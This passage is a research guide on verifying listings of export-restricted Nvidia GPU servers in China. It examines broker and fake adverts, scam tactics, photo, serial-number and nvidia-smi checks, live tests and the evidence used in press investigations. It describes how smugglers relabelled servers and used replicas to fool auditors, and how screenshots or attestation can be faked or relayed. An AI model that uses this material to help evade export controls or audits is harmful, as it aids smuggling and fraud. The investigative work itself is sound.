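Brokers who advertise goods they have yet to find are harder to classify. They pay almost nothing to post an advert, and they learn from each reply what buyers want and how much they will pay. If a serious customer appears, the broker starts looking for a server. Many of these adverts are therefore a kind of market research, but they can be sincere, because the broker may well be able to find a machine. A vendor with a particular machine in mind can usually name the server maker, the memory and the networking cards, while a broker who is still looking tends to ask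 what configuration the buyer wants.

A vendor who presents forward orders as spot stock can attract customers who won't wait weeks for delivery, then use their deposits to pay the supplier. If the supplier delivers, the buyer gets a real server late. If not, the outcome looks much like deposit fraud, even though the vendor meant to deliver. Repeated searches can help identify these listings, because a vendor who advertises the same ten "spot" servers for three months during a shortage probably doesn't have them on hand.

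Brokers can also invent or inflate demand. *Two buyers each seek 128 H100 units; suppliers question authenticity* (2026), a report from the Chinese market-data company SMM, describes two customers who were each looking to lease 128 H100 servers, or 1,024 GPUs, in July 2026. Suppliers doubted that the requests were real. The identical numbers could mean that two brokers were passing on one customer's request. A researcher who uses "wanted" posts to measure demand would then count that request twice.

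The same report provides a rough check on vendors' claims about stock. One provider said that no single supplier could deliver 128 H100 servers as a cluster. In the forum posts Grunewald and Fist found in 2024, vendors who gave a figure for servers claimed an average of around 1,200 GPUs, or about 150 servers. The comparison isn't exact, because the later figure concerns leasing and the market had changed. Still, many of those vendors were probably describing what they thought they could obtain through their contacts.

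### Stock abroad and misleading prices

A vendor can truthfully call a server in a Hong Kong warehouse spot stock, since the term covers goods in any location. The buyer may find out only later that the price excludes import tax and customs clearance. Phrases such as "delivered in Hong Kong" (香港交货) and prices in US dollars help to identify these offers. If the vendor doesn't give a location, the researcher should record it as unknown.

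Placeholder prices are the least harmful false claims in listings. Shopping sites require a price, so a seller who wants to negotiate privately may enter 1 yuan or 9,999,999 yuan. Such sellers often use the description to tell buyers to ask for the real price. Researchers should record placeholder prices as missing data, because even a few can badly distort an average.

Sellers can use a plausible low price as bait. 骆 and 钟 (2026), in *比市面便宜近万元？*, report that on 5 November 2026 a man in Hangzhou saw a video offering cheap graphics cards and messaged the vendor, who quoted 8,600 yuan for an RTX 5070 Ti and 9,300 for an RTX 5080. The vendor then sent him a link to a shop where the price was much higher than agreed. The vendor blamed the site's "price protection" rules and sent him to a second-hand platform, where he paid 10,200 yuan.

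The local police station's account, published in 凤凰网's *小伙刷到英伟达显卡降价近万元，立即下单，被骗15800余元* (2026), gives the clearest description of what happened next. A risk warning appeared in the buyer's payment app, and he followed the instructions on the screen. Soon afterwards the order showed the goods as received. The vendor gave him a QR code for "customer service", and the person who answered persuaded him to share his screen and enter his bank password. He lost more than 15,800 yuan.

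The two cards in this case were not restricted GPUs and may not have existed. For an investigator, the useful sign of a scam is the move from one site to another after the buyer and seller agree on a price. A low price alone is harder to interpret, because prices can rise so quickly that an offer that looks like bait may just be an old advert. Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* reports that the price of an A100 server roughly tripled in less than a year, and that the price of a B300 system doubled in six months to more than 8 million yuan.

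### What shopping platforms can prevent

Shopping platforms protect buyers mainly through escrow. The buyer pays the platform or its payment service, which holds the money until the buyer confirms that the goods have arrived. Sellers therefore can't profit by simply not shipping the goods. A buyer who receives a hollow card also has some time to plug it in and ask for a refund. The protection fails if the buyer confirms too early, or if a fraudster gets the order marked as received, as happened in Hangzhou.

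Seller ratings discourage fraud because a vendor with years of good reviews risks losing that reputation. They are less useful for expensive items, since a seller can build up good reviews on cheap cables and then sell one fake RTX 5090. Some second-hand platforms offer to inspect goods before delivery. An inspector who turned the card on would catch a plastic dummy or a card with no processor, but would need a longer test to find one that crashes after an hour of heavy use.

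Buyers can cheat too. Tom's Hardware describes a case in which someone bought a working RTX 4090 on eBay, removed the processor and memory, and returned the card. An honest seller might therefore refuse returns or prefer to meet in person, so "no returns" is a weaker sign of fraud than it seems.

These protections do little for someone buying a data-centre server. The shop page or video often only starts a conversation, which moves to WeChat and ends with a contract and a bank transfer, so the platform has no order to cancel and no money to refund. A rating on the original page may not be for the company that receives the payment. The buyer can inspect the server or pay in stages, but only if the vendor agrees. The buyer can also go to court despite the US restrictions. A Chinese court accepted the case over Super Telecom's H800s, but the customer was still trying to recover its money two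 years after signing the contract.

A listing on a well-run platform is better evidence if the sale also takes place there. For most eight-GPU servers, the platform's reputation is very weak evidence that the offer is genuine.

### The unknown share of false listings

Nobody has published a measured rate of false listings for restricted GPUs, and Grunewald and Fist don't estimate how many of the listings they discuss were fake. The repairers' cases can't provide a rate either, because people with working cards have no reason to send them to a repairer. Three of the four RTX 4090s in the 2025 case were fake, but the customer had sent them in because they didn't work.

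The closest thing to a test is an old investigation by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO set up a fictitious company, joined two online platforms for electronic parts and asked for quotes on military-grade components. It bought 16 parts from 13 vendors in China, and none of the parts was legitimate, according to *DOD Supply Chain* (2012).

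The 100% rate is less damning than it sounds because GAO designed nine of the 16 orders so that no genuine part could fill them. Four were for part numbers that GAO had made up, and five were for parts with a date code later than the last date of manufacture. An honest vendor would have had to turn down all nine. The other seven orders were for rare or obsolete parts, and a laboratory classed all seven parts received as suspected counterfeits.

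If GAO had chosen those orders at random, a result of seven out of seven would suggest that at least 65% of such offers were false (the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence range). But GAO deliberately chose from the vendors with the lowest prices among the 396 that replied to its requests, and the more expensive ones may have been more honest. GAO warns against using the results to estimate how common counterfeits are.

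The rate would be a poor guide to GPU listings even if GAO's sample had been random. GAO was looking for parts that manufacturers had stopped making, so genuine stock was scarce, whereas Nvidia was still producing the B300 in 2026. The parts were also small components that a forger could sand down and print with a new number. The laboratory needed solvents, X-rays and electron microscopes to test them, while a buyer can find out that a GPU is dead by switching it on. GAO also received something for every order, so its results don't measure how often vendors take a deposit and send nothing.

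A similar test for restricted GPUs would need a random sample of listings and a real attempt to buy from each one. This might be affordable for gaming cards, but ten B300 systems would cost about $11 million at 2026 prices. The results might also soon be out of date, because shortages encourage fraud. Tom's Hardware linked the fake RTX 4080 to the shortage of memory chips, and the Hangzhou police cited rising prices as background to their case. The share of false listings may therefore be highest when real chips are hardest to find, and a jump in adverts at such a time could be partly a jump in fraud.

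## Reading photos, videos, labels and serial numbers

Researchers can check the pictures in a listing without contacting the vendor or paying for anything. Pictures are mainly evidence of whether the item is genuine and where it was photographed. They are much weaker evidence that the vendor has the item, because a vendor can copy someone else's photo in seconds.

### Finding a picture's earlier uses

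A reverse-image search reduces a picture to a set of visual features and looks for other pictures with similar ones. Google, Yandex and Baidu cover different parts of the web, so trying all three can find more matches. Taobao's own image search (拍立淘) finds product pages from a photo. For a video, the researcher saves several still frames and searches for each. Cropping the picture to the machine, or flipping it, sometimes finds a match that a search with the original did not.

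If a reverse image search finds the picture in a server maker's brochure, the vendor probably copied it. The vendor may still have the GPUs, since shops use stock photos for ordinary goods too, but the picture adds no evidence beyond the listing's text. Finding no match is only weak evidence that the picture shows the vendor's own goods, because the vendor could have copied it from a WeChat group, which search engines don't index, or made it with an AI image generator.

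Comparing listings by eye can reveal connections that search engines miss. Useful details include a scratch on the case, a crushed corner on a carton, a crooked strip of tape or the pattern of the floor. Two different photos of the same scratched server are more informative than one photo used in both listings, because they show that the listings probably concern one machine and, if the backgrounds differ, that somebody has moved it. In the earlier example of six brokers advertising one owner's ten servers, such matching might have revealed the double counting. Matching works badly for new servers in clean boxes, which all look alike.

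### Working out the place and date

A phone usually stores the time, the camera model and sometimes the GPS coordinates in each photo file. Most platforms remove this metadata during upload, so a picture saved from a shop page or a Douyin video rarely has any. A photo sent over WeChat as an "original" (原图) may still have it, but anyone can edit metadata with free software.

The researcher therefore depends mostly on what is visible. A safety notice in simplified characters suggests mainland China, while traditional characters suggest Hong Kong or Taiwan. Hong Kong phone numbers have eight digits and mainland mobile numbers have eleven. A courier label may include a city and a date. Power sockets are less useful in photos of data centres than in photos of homes, because data centres in many countries use the same connectors. Several Chinese platforms also display the province or country of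 an account's internet connection (IP属地), but at best this locates the person posting, and the server may be somewhere else.

Details like these usually limit when a photo or screenshot could have been taken. If a photo shows a courier label dated 3 November, it was taken between that date and the date of the post. Screenshots of nvidia-smi, a tool that comes with Nvidia's driver and lists a computer's GPUs, normally include the driver's version number, so a screenshot showing a version released in October can't be from August. The date at the top of the screenshot is less useful because, according to Nvidia's documentation, it is the system's own time, which the user can change.

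Genuine footage of a working server may come from outside China. The supplier who spoke to 财经杂志 said that when his company orders from one of Nvidia's first-tier distributors, the machine has to be switched on in a third country before it goes through Hong Kong to the mainland. Zhang, the broker who lost the AMD deal, also travelled to third countries to help inspect goods. A video from one of these inspections would show a real B300, but the machine might still be weeks from Shenzhen. The supplier also warned that authorities could seize a machine on the way, in which case the seller could still have the video but not the machine.

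### Comparing the hardware with the named model

The next step is to compare the listing with the manufacturer's pictures and specifications for the exact model. Network ports are a good first check because they are visible from outside and easy to count. NVIDIA's *DGX B300* page lists eight OSFP ports, which are sockets for fast network cables. The earlier DGX B200 has four, so a photo of a DGX with four such ports is unlikely to show a B300.

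This test works only for the DGX, Nvidia's own server. Supermicro, Dell and Asus arrange their machines differently, and some let the customer choose the network cards, so the researcher needs pictures from the right maker. The front of a closed server is especially weak evidence, because a maker may sell the same case with H100s or H200s, and the one in the photo may contain no GPUs.

Photos of the inside of a machine are better evidence. Lockwood, who writes about supercomputer hardware, photographed the main board of a GB300, a model built for large liquid-cooled racks, at Nvidia's 2025 conference. From top to bottom, it had orange connectors, four B300 GPUs, two Grace processors and four copper-coloured network cards. In the older GB200, the same number of GPUs and processors sat on two identical boards. If a vendor shows two small boards and calls them a GB300, the claim is doubtful,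 though manufacturers sometimes change a design between a trade show and production.

Some differences that matter for export law are hard to see. The H800 has slower links between GPUs than the H100, but the two cards look much the same, so a researcher needs a label or a screen to tell them apart.

### What each identifier reveals

| Identifier | What it identifies | Who can look it up | What an outsider learns | How easy it is to copy, hide or fake |
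|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carton label | The product packed in the box, often with its serial number | The server maker or distributor | Maker and model, sometimes a date or destination | Very easy to reprint; the box may be empty |
| Part number | A type of board or a configuration | Anyone, if the maker or a parts dealer has published it | Which version the item should be | Very easy to copy, because every unit of that type has the same one |
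| Card serial number | One GPU board | Nvidia and its sales partners | Little, unless the same number appears elsewhere | Easy to cover up, copy or reprint |
| Server serial number or service tag | One server, as the maker built it | The maker, and for some brands the public | Often the model and warranty dates | Easy to cover up; a sticker can move to another machine |
| Product name in nvidia-smi | The GPU model | Anyone who can see the screen | The model that the software detected | Easy to edit in a screenshot |
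| Device ID in nvidia-smi | The GPU model, as a code | Anyone, in public lists of device codes | Whether the code fits the product name | Easy to edit, though forgers may overlook it |
| Unique ID (UUID) in nvidia-smi | One GPU | Nobody, in any public register | Whether two screenshots show the same GPU | Easy to crop out or edit |

According to NVIDIA's (2023) guide to finding serial numbers, the number on a data-centre card is on a sticker near the metal bracket, beside a barcode. A phone can scan the barcode, which vendors sometimes leave visible when they blur the digits. If both are legible, they should match. The researcher can then search for the number online and in other listings. The guide includes several sample serial numbers, all with 13 digits, and a careless forger could copy one.

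A part number identifies a type of board, while a serial number identifies a single unit. In one of the guide's examples, a server's management system shows both for a board of A100s, along with a production date in April 2021. The date can be more useful than either number. For example, a 2024 production date would disprove a vendor's claim that an A800 is old stock from before the October 2023 rule.

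Server makers add their own serial number, which Dell calls a service tag. Anyone can enter a tag on Dell's support site and see which model it belongs to and how long the warranty lasts. If the photo shows an eight-GPU server and the tag belongs to a laptop, the label is false. A match is less conclusive, because a forger could have copied the tag from a photo of a real server, and an owner may have replaced the GPUs since Dell shipped the machine.

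An honest seller has a good reason to hide serial numbers, since the manufacturer might use them to trace the first buyer. A blurred sticker is therefore not a sign of fraud, but it prevents outsiders from checking the item, so the listing is weaker evidence than one with a legible number.

### Reading an nvidia-smi screen

According to NVIDIA, the serial number shown in nvidia-smi should match the one printed on the board, but the UUID doesn't correspond to any label. A video that moves from the sticker to the screen can therefore link the board to the nvidia-smi output only through the serial number. Several GPUs on one board may share a board serial, so a repeated serial isn't necessarily suspicious, but a repeated UUID is suspicious because each GPU should have its own.

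For GeForce gaming cards, however, nvidia-smi may not report a serial number. A contributor to *Nvidia gpu serial numbers*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, looked through output posted online and found that the serial number for these cards was always "N/A". The contributor suggested using the UUID instead. A missing serial number is therefore expected in nvidia-smi output for an RTX 5090.

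The device ID is a second way to check the model. On an H100 module it appears as 0x233010DE, in which 2330 is the code for the model and 10DE the code for Nvidia. If someone changes only the name in a screenshot from a weaker GPU, the device ID will still show the weaker GPU's code. Memory size is another check. The DGX B300 has 2.3 terabytes of GPU memory, or about 288 gigabytes for each of its eight GPUs. The screen may show several per cent less, because error correction and the driver use some of it. If it shows about 180 gigabytes per GPU, the machine probably has B200s.

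These checks catch only careless forgeries. The output is plain text, so a few lines of code could print a perfect copy for a video. A vendor can also rent a GPU from a cloud provider for an hour and record a genuine screen, with the right name, device ID and memory, without owning the GPU. Faked screenshots already circulate in the B300 trade, among buyers as well as vendors. 财经杂志 reports that when Zhou asked a supposed customer for proof of funds, the customer sent a screenshot of large bank transactions that turned out to be fake.

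Many servers also have a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that manages the server. NVIDIA explains how to find GPU serial numbers through the controllers in Dell, HPE and Lenovo servers, though some other controllers can't display them. A screen from the controller is more useful than nvidia-smi alone if it includes the server's own serial number, because that ties the GPUs to a particular server. The strongest video would show, in one continuous shot, the sticker on the server's case, the matching serial number on this screen and the list of eight GPUs.

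### How smugglers have moved and copied serial numbers

The serial number on a server's label can match the one on its screen and still be false. In December 2024, Reuters reported on an investigation by The Information into Supermicro servers. According to the Reuters report carried by ThePrint, customers duplicated the serial numbers of their Nvidia servers and attached them to other machines. In some cases, smugglers also changed the numbers in the servers' operating systems. In Business Standard's version, five people involved in smuggling said they had so far escaped detection during Supermicro's recent inspections.

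The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2026) alleges a much bigger operation, in which a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, many of which went on to China. The defendants allegedly put thousands of non-working replicas where the real servers were supposed to be, to deceive the manufacturer's auditors. Before a later inspection by the US Commerce Department, surveillance cameras recorded two men using a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial number stickers. One of the men, a broker, pleaded guilty, while Supermicro's co-founder denies the charges, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* (2026).

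The replicas were meant to convince inspectors that the servers had never left Southeast Asia. If they were good enough to show an auditor, they would also work in a listing photo. An ordinary scammer can use someone else's photo for free, so is less likely to pay to build a replica.

Under this scheme, a smuggler who needs the original sticker for a replica may send the real server to China without one, or with a serial number from another machine. A missing or mismatched label in a photo could therefore mean either that the server is fake or that it is genuine and was smuggled.

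### Pictures in published investigations

Pictures that the Financial Times obtained for its July 2025 investigation into smuggled Nvidia chips showed Supermicro, Dell and Asus logos on packaging and on racks during installation, according to PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion worth*. On Chinese social media, vendors were advertising boxes with some of these logos, according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*.

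The logos are good evidence of which brands vendors were offering. They don't show which GPUs were inside, how the servers reached China, or whether the makers were involved, and the makers denied knowing how their products got there. An installed rack is better evidence than a carton, because somebody must have unpacked the equipment and put it in place. The newspaper's reporters also examined sales contracts and company filings, so their case didn't depend on pictures. Zuhair's *NVIDIA’s GB200 “AI Servers” Are Reportedly Being Smuggled Into China* cites those documents as the evidence of demand for B200 systems. The reporters could not verify that vendors offering GB200 systems had them in China, although many vendors publicly said they did.

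Grunewald and Fist describe the goods in their collection of listing photos only as "supposedly smuggled". The photos do show that many vendors did more than type a model number. They may be most useful to other researchers, who can search the published overview for copied pictures and for the same machine in several listings. This could show whether the estimate of around 70 vendors is too high.

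The third example dates from November 2026, when Byron Wan, who follows Chinese technology, drew attention to Douyin videos of a claimed B300 server from an account called 算力姐妹花 (roughly "computing-power sisters"). The videos are evidence that someone was promoting a B300 on one of China's most popular apps while the United States still barred the chip, which supports the other reports of open selling that month. A researcher would need to match the machine's ports or boards to the maker's pictures, or read a legible label, to establish that it was a B300. Even then, the account could belong to a broker filming someone else's server, much as Zhang used Douyin to announce a deal he had lost.

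### A worked example

Suppose that on 1 December 2026 a vendor on Xianyu advertises an eight-GPU B300 server as spot stock in Shenzhen. The listing has three photos and an nvidia-smi screenshot.

The first photo shows the front of a server. A reverse-image search finds it on the manufacturer's website, so the researcher sets it aside. The second shows an open carton with a crushed corner and a Supermicro label. The vendor has blurred the serial number but left the barcode readable, and a search for the barcode's number finds nothing. But on 10 November another account posted a different photo of a carton with the same crushed corner and barcode. A notice on the wall in that photo is written in traditional characters and includes an eight-digit phone number. The third photo shows the back of the server, where the ports match Supermicro's pictures of its B300 model, not its B200 model.

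The screenshot lists eight B300s with plausible memory and eight different UUIDs, and it shows a driver version that Nvidia released in late October. But the screenshot includes no serial number that the researcher can compare with the carton, so it could come from any B300 server in the world.

The server probably exists. Two different photos show the same box, and the ports match the named model, though the screenshot adds very little. The vendor could have put another machine's label on the box or photographed a different server for the third picture, but either would take more effort than most scams need.

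The pictures don't show whether the vendor has the server in China today, and only the listing's text mentions Shenzhen. The best clue to the server's location is the notice, which suggests that the carton was in Hong Kong on or before 10 November. A buyer may have imported it to Shenzhen since then, but it is just as possible that the server hasn't moved and that the vendor on Xianyu is a broker using the owner's photos.

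The researcher should record a probable B300 server, last seen probably in Hong Kong, with an unknown holder. The researcher should also count the two listings as one lot and leave it out of any estimate of stock on the mainland. A new photo of the same carton with a handwritten date beside it would help a little, and a live demonstration at the buyer's request would help more.

### Why a viewer cannot use device attestation

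Device attestation identifies a GPU much more reliably than a sticker does. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have supported it since the H100 as part of confidential computing, a set of features that protect data from other people with access to the machine. Each GPU receives a secret key during manufacture that is meant never to leave the chip, and Nvidia issues a certificate for the matching public key. To check the GPU, a verifier sends it a random number. The GPU uses its secret key to sign a report containing that number and details of its firmware. The verifier uses Nvidia's certificate to confirm that the signature came from a genuine Nvidia GPU.

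A forger can't pass this test by relabelling an old chip, because the old chip doesn't have the right key. Replaying a recorded answer fails too, since each test uses a new random number.

Someone looking at a listing can't send that number, because the check needs a running machine with the right software and a vendor willing to connect it. A video of a screen showing "attestation successful" is no better evidence than any other video, because the viewer didn't choose the number and can't inspect the signature.

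A buyer who could run the test would still not learn who owns the GPU or where it is. The vendor could pass the random number on to a rented server in another country and send back the server's answer. Grunewald and Fist want chip designers to add software that lets owners prove their chips are outside China. One way is to measure how quickly a chip replies to a computer in a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond can't be more than about 100 kilometres away. Under the proposal, BIS would require overseas owners to provide such proof as a condition of importing the chips. The results would go to regulators and manufacturers, so a researcher looking at a Xianyu page wouldn't see them.

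## Testing whether a seller has the goods

After checking a listing's pictures, an investigator has to deal with the vendor to learn more. The aim is usually proof of possession, meaning evidence that the vendor controls a particular working device at a particular time. The steps below run roughly from cheapest to most expensive, but the more expensive steps don't always give stronger evidence. For example, a signed contract for servers that never arrive is weaker evidence of stock than ten minutes of live video.

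| Step | Claims it supports | How it can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reply to a message | Hardly any, though it shows that the vendor is active | Anyone can say yes |
| Detailed quote | A buyer can get the item at that price (weakly) | A broker can pass on an owner's figures |
| Dated photo made on request | The vendor has the item, or knows someone who does | The owner may take the photo for a broker, or software may add the date |
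| Live video test | The item is genuine and the vendor has access to it | The machine may be borrowed, rented or abroad |
| Inspection in person | The item is genuine and in China, if the site is there | The goods may belong to someone else, or nobody switches them on |
| Contract or delivery record | A buyer can get the item at that price; a delivery record also suggests that the vendor had it | Papers can be forged, and vendors can break contracts |
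| Purchase with independent testing | All four, for one item delivered in China | The vendor may have no others |

### Replies and quotes

A reply shows that somebody still answers messages to the account, which helps to weed out abandoned adverts. "Yes, we have it" adds little because a seller without stock can say the same. Answers are more informative when vendors turn some requests down. In Reuters' *Inside China’s underground market for high-end Nvidia AI chips* (2023), 10 vendors in Hong Kong and mainland China described getting small numbers of A100s easily. Only one claimed to be able to get H100s, which had gone on the market about three months earlier. If the reporters asked all ten about both chips, nine could have falsely claimed to have access to H100s but didn't, which makes their answers about the A100 more believable.

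An investigator can test a seller in the first message by asking about several models, including one too new for anyone in the trade to have. A seller who offers all of them is probably a broker. GAO used the same approach when it ordered parts with made-up part numbers.

It also matters whether vendors say they *have* the goods or can *get* them. In the Wall Street Journal's July 2024 investigation, some merchants said they had up to dozens of chips in stock and could deliver larger pre-orders in one to two weeks. A month later, a Shenzhen vendor offered New York Times reporters delivery in two weeks, according to Swanson and Fu in *With smugglers and front companies, China is skirting US AI bans*. A vendor can honestly take orders for later delivery without having any chips in stock.

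A broker who doesn't have a server can still give a detailed quote by asking the owner for its exact model, processors, memory, network cards and location, the number available and who pays the import tax. One way to test whether a seller has the server is to ask a question that only someone standing next to it could easily answer, such as which slots are empty. A long delay suggests that the seller is passing the question along, though the seller may just be busy. If two sellers send quotes with the same odd configuration or the same typo, they are probably offering the same lot.

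### Photos and live tests

The investigator asks the vendor for a new photo that shows the serial number next to a handwritten note with the date and an unusual word. This used to rule out photos copied from other listings, but image-editing software can now add a convincing note to an old picture in seconds. A short video filmed while moving around the machine is harder to fake. If a broker forwards the request to the owner, the photo still shows that the machine exists and that the broker can reach the person who controls it.

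A live video test is much better because the investigator can choose what happens next. In a thorough test, the vendor might film the label on the server's case, then use a keyboard plugged into the server to type a random number the investigator has just picked. The vendor runs nvidia-smi, then a program that keeps all eight GPUs busy, and the temperature and power readings on the screen rise. Next, the vendor pulls out the network cables. If the program keeps running and the readings keep changing, the GPUs are probably in that machine, because a vendor logged in to a rented server somewhere else would lose the connection. Finally, the vendor walks out to the street with the camera still on.

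Pulling out the cables has become a more useful test since November 2026, because it is now cheaper for a fraudster to rent a real B300 for an afternoon. Stan reports that data centres in Asia looked for other customers after the new US rule on remote access, and that rental prices for computing power dipped.

Many honest vendors would refuse such a test. An eight-GPU B300 server draws more than ten kilowatts, so an owner can't simply plug it in at a warehouse, and unpacking it would make it harder to sell as new. An investigator can instead ask for a live look at the sealed carton and its label, but this would only show that the seller has a box, which may not contain the server.

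People in the trade test hardware themselves when they can. A viewer of Gamers Nexus met a smuggler who drives around the western United States with a GPU testing rig in his Prius. He deals in graphics cards, which are far easier than servers to test in a car.

Even a perfect live test shows only that the seller has access to a working machine. A data-centre employee could film the employer's server at night, and several brokers could take turns showing the same machine. The investigator should therefore record the serial numbers from every test and compare them.

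### Visiting the goods

A visit shows the location better than video does. The visitor can also read the labels, count the network ports, look inside the case and ask someone to turn the server on. If nobody turns it on, a convincing replica could pass. Zhou's sighting of a B300 near the Hong Kong border, after he gave up his phone, is stronger evidence than a photo would have been, but readers have to rely on his word and his ability to recognise the machine.

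Seeing a server in a warehouse doesn't show who owns it. A warehouse may store goods for several owners, and a broker may show customers all of the goods. It helps to ask for a storage receipt in the seller's name, or to ask the warehouse staff whose permission they need to release the server.

Even an accurate inspection can mislead about what happens to the GPUs later. In the Malaysian case from The Information, the order for 2,400 H100s was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff, according to a passage quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). An inspector at the rented data centre would have found genuine GPUs in the buyer's possession, weeks before they left for China.

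Vendors also move. When Reuters reporters returned to Shenzhen's Huaqiangbei market in December 2023, six months after their first visit, the vendors they had interviewed were gone, so nobody could repeat the original interviews. Other sellers said they didn't know why the vendors had left, and Reuters couldn't establish the reason. Publicity or tighter US rules may have frightened them off, or they may have found a cheaper stall.

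### Contracts and delivery records

In the New York Times investigation, a business owner told Swanson and Fu that he had recently shipped servers with more than 2,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips from Hong Kong to the mainland. He showed them photos and a message in which he and his supplier arranged the delivery for $103 million. That price is plausible, at a little over $400,000 per eight-GPU server. But someone inventing a deal would also choose plausible figures, and the photos and message came from the business owner himself.

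A record is more convincing if it comes from someone with no reason to help the vendor, such as the buyer's bank, a courier or a customs office, though they rarely share their files with reporters. A contract alone is weaker evidence than any of these records. Super Telecom had a contract and half the money in advance, but most of the H800s didn't arrive.

Public tenders are a useful exception to the secrecy. Reuters' *China acquired recently banned Nvidia chips in Super Micro, Dell servers* (2024) used them to show that Chinese universities and research institutes had obtained restricted chips through resellers. The reporters looked only at tenders with an announced winner. Reuters explained that Chinese law requires the agency running a tender to check that a supplier can fulfil it before naming the winner. Winning bids have therefore gone through a check that forum posts have not, though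 the agency could do it badly and the supplier could still fail to deliver.

C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that traces illicit trade, helped the New York Times with this kind of evidence. C4ADS (2024) reviewed over 100,000 procurement documents and identified 12 state-affiliated buyers of restricted Nvidia chips. It also found trade records of a Vietnamese company that appeared to import servers from Taiwan marked as containing restricted chips, and that sent similar hardware to a recipient in Beijing. Matching serial numbers would be needed to show that the same servers made both trips. C4ADS (2026) has since combined Chinese government records with Southeast Asian trade data and company data to trace three likely routes to Chinese users, one of which is direct purchase by universities.

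Loan records can reveal hardware that nobody has advertised. *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (The Business Times, 2026) says Bloomberg reported in November 2026 that the equipment at a Chinese data centre included a GB300 NVL72, a rack with 72 Blackwell GPUs. *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) reports that a company called Shuoyao had pledged the rack as security for a loan, and that Bloomberg traced it to the server maker Gigabyte. That doesn't mean Gigabyte sold the rack to China. But a lender normally has good reason to make sure that its security exists, while a vendor's potential customers often never check whether the goods do.

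Criminal investigators rely heavily on records as well. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal to track chips through mobile networks, notes that investigators in several US cases reconstructed the chips' route from shipping and payment records months or years later. Investigators can demand those records from banks and freight companies, while a journalist usually has to wait for the indictment to learn what they show.

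### How much a live test should change one's mind

An investigator can use Bayes' rule to update the odds that a seller has the goods after seeing a test result. The updated odds are the odds before the test multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the seller has the goods divided by its probability if the seller doesn't.

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an investigator thinks a vendor is as likely as not to have an advertised B300 server, so the prior odds are 1 to 1. Suppose also that 80% of real holders would pass a live video test, and that 10% of other vendors would pass by borrowing a machine or faking the video. A pass is then eight times likelier from a real holder:

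posterior odds = 1 × (0.80 ÷ 0.10) = 8

probability = 8 ÷ (8 + 1) ≈ 89%

The result depends heavily on the assumed share of vendors who have the goods. If only one in five does, the prior odds are 1 to 4, and the same pass raises the probability to 67%. Nobody has measured the share of false listings, so an investigator should try several assumptions and report the range of results.

A second test of the same vendor usually adds less than the first, because a broker who borrowed the owner's server for one test can borrow it again for the next. Two passes would multiply the odds by 64, giving a probability of about 98%, only if the results were independent. A different kind of evidence, such as a storage receipt, would help more than another video.

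A vendor's refusal to be tested is a reason for doubt but a poor reason to call the vendor a fraud. If 90% of vendors without the goods would refuse or fail the test, and 50% of vendors with the goods would refuse because their servers are still boxed, a refusal lowers the probability that the vendor has the goods from 50% to about 36%.

The 89% is also only the probability that the vendor has a server. If 70% of the servers that pass such tests are on the Chinese mainland, the probability that this vendor has one there is about 62%. The investigator would need the walk to the street, or a visit, to be more certain.

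### What the main investigations checked

Much of what outsiders know about these vendors comes from six press investigations, which differ a lot in how close the reporters got to the hardware.

| Investigation | People contacted | Best evidence that chips existed | What remained untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters, June 2023 | 10 vendors, two of them in person, and two buyers | A university department that had bought four A100s | The vendors' stock |
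| Wall Street Journal, July 2024 | 25 of more than 70 distributors | A student's account of carrying six chips | The distributors' claims about supply |
| New York Times, August 2024 | 11 of nearly 100 shops, plus officials, executives and analysts | Procurement documents, and papers for a $103 million delivery | The contents of that delivery |
| Financial Times, July 2025 | People in the trade | Sales contracts, company filings and photos | Offers of GB200 systems |
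| Gamers Nexus, August 2025 | Middlemen, repairers and users | GPUs that the team saw with users and repairers | Large stocks in warehouses |
| Washington Post, November 2026 | Vendors in Shenzhen | Price quotes | The hardware |

The buyers in the Reuters article may be its best evidence that sellers had the cards. Vinci Chow, an economics lecturer at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, said his department had obtained four A100s from local vendors. Ivan Lau, who co-founded a Hong Kong startup, was still negotiating for two to four A100s, and his vendors had told him that the cards came without a warranty. A buyer who already has the cards has little reason to exaggerate how easy they are to get. But Reuters gives no date for the university's purchase, so those cards may have arrived before the US restrictions.

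Later papers disagree about whether the Wall Street Journal "verified" 25 distributors or only spoke to them. The confusion comes from the Journal's own article, which said that it "got in direct contact with" 25 distributors and then reported what many of the "verified sellers" said about their supplies. "Verified" probably means that the Journal confirmed these were real sellers, though a reader could easily think that it had confirmed their stock. The supply figures are the sellers' own, and the Journal described the goods as what distributors "purport to be" restricted chips. Epoch AI's description, that the Journal "spoke to" 25 distributors, is safer.

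Semafor's *China's underground AI chip market* (2024) reports that a student told the Journal he had earned $600 for carrying six Nvidia chips through Singapore customs. His account concerns a particular journey with particular chips, while most distributors described what they could supply in general. It leaves open whether anyone tested the chips.

The "11 vendors" in the New York Times investigation may include carriers, since representatives of the 11 companies said they "sold or transported" banned Nvidia chips, according to Business Insider. They were describing past deals, which is more informative than promising to find something. The investigation also drew on more than 85 interviews and visits to companies in Beijing, Kunshan and Shenzhen. Its main advantage over the two earlier investigations is that the procurement documents came from the buyers' side. A university has no obvious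 reason to invent a purchase, whereas vendors might exaggerate their stock.

The Financial Times probably had the best evidence of actual sales. Contracts name the parties, the goods and the price, and reporters can check them against company filings to see whether the parties exist and could have made the deal. This helped them identify individual sellers, including Gate of the Era, which by Epoch AI's account handled almost $400 million in chips while the United States barred the H20. The reporters failed to verify the GB200 offers, which is somewhat reassuring because it suggests that they separated documented sales from vendors' claims.

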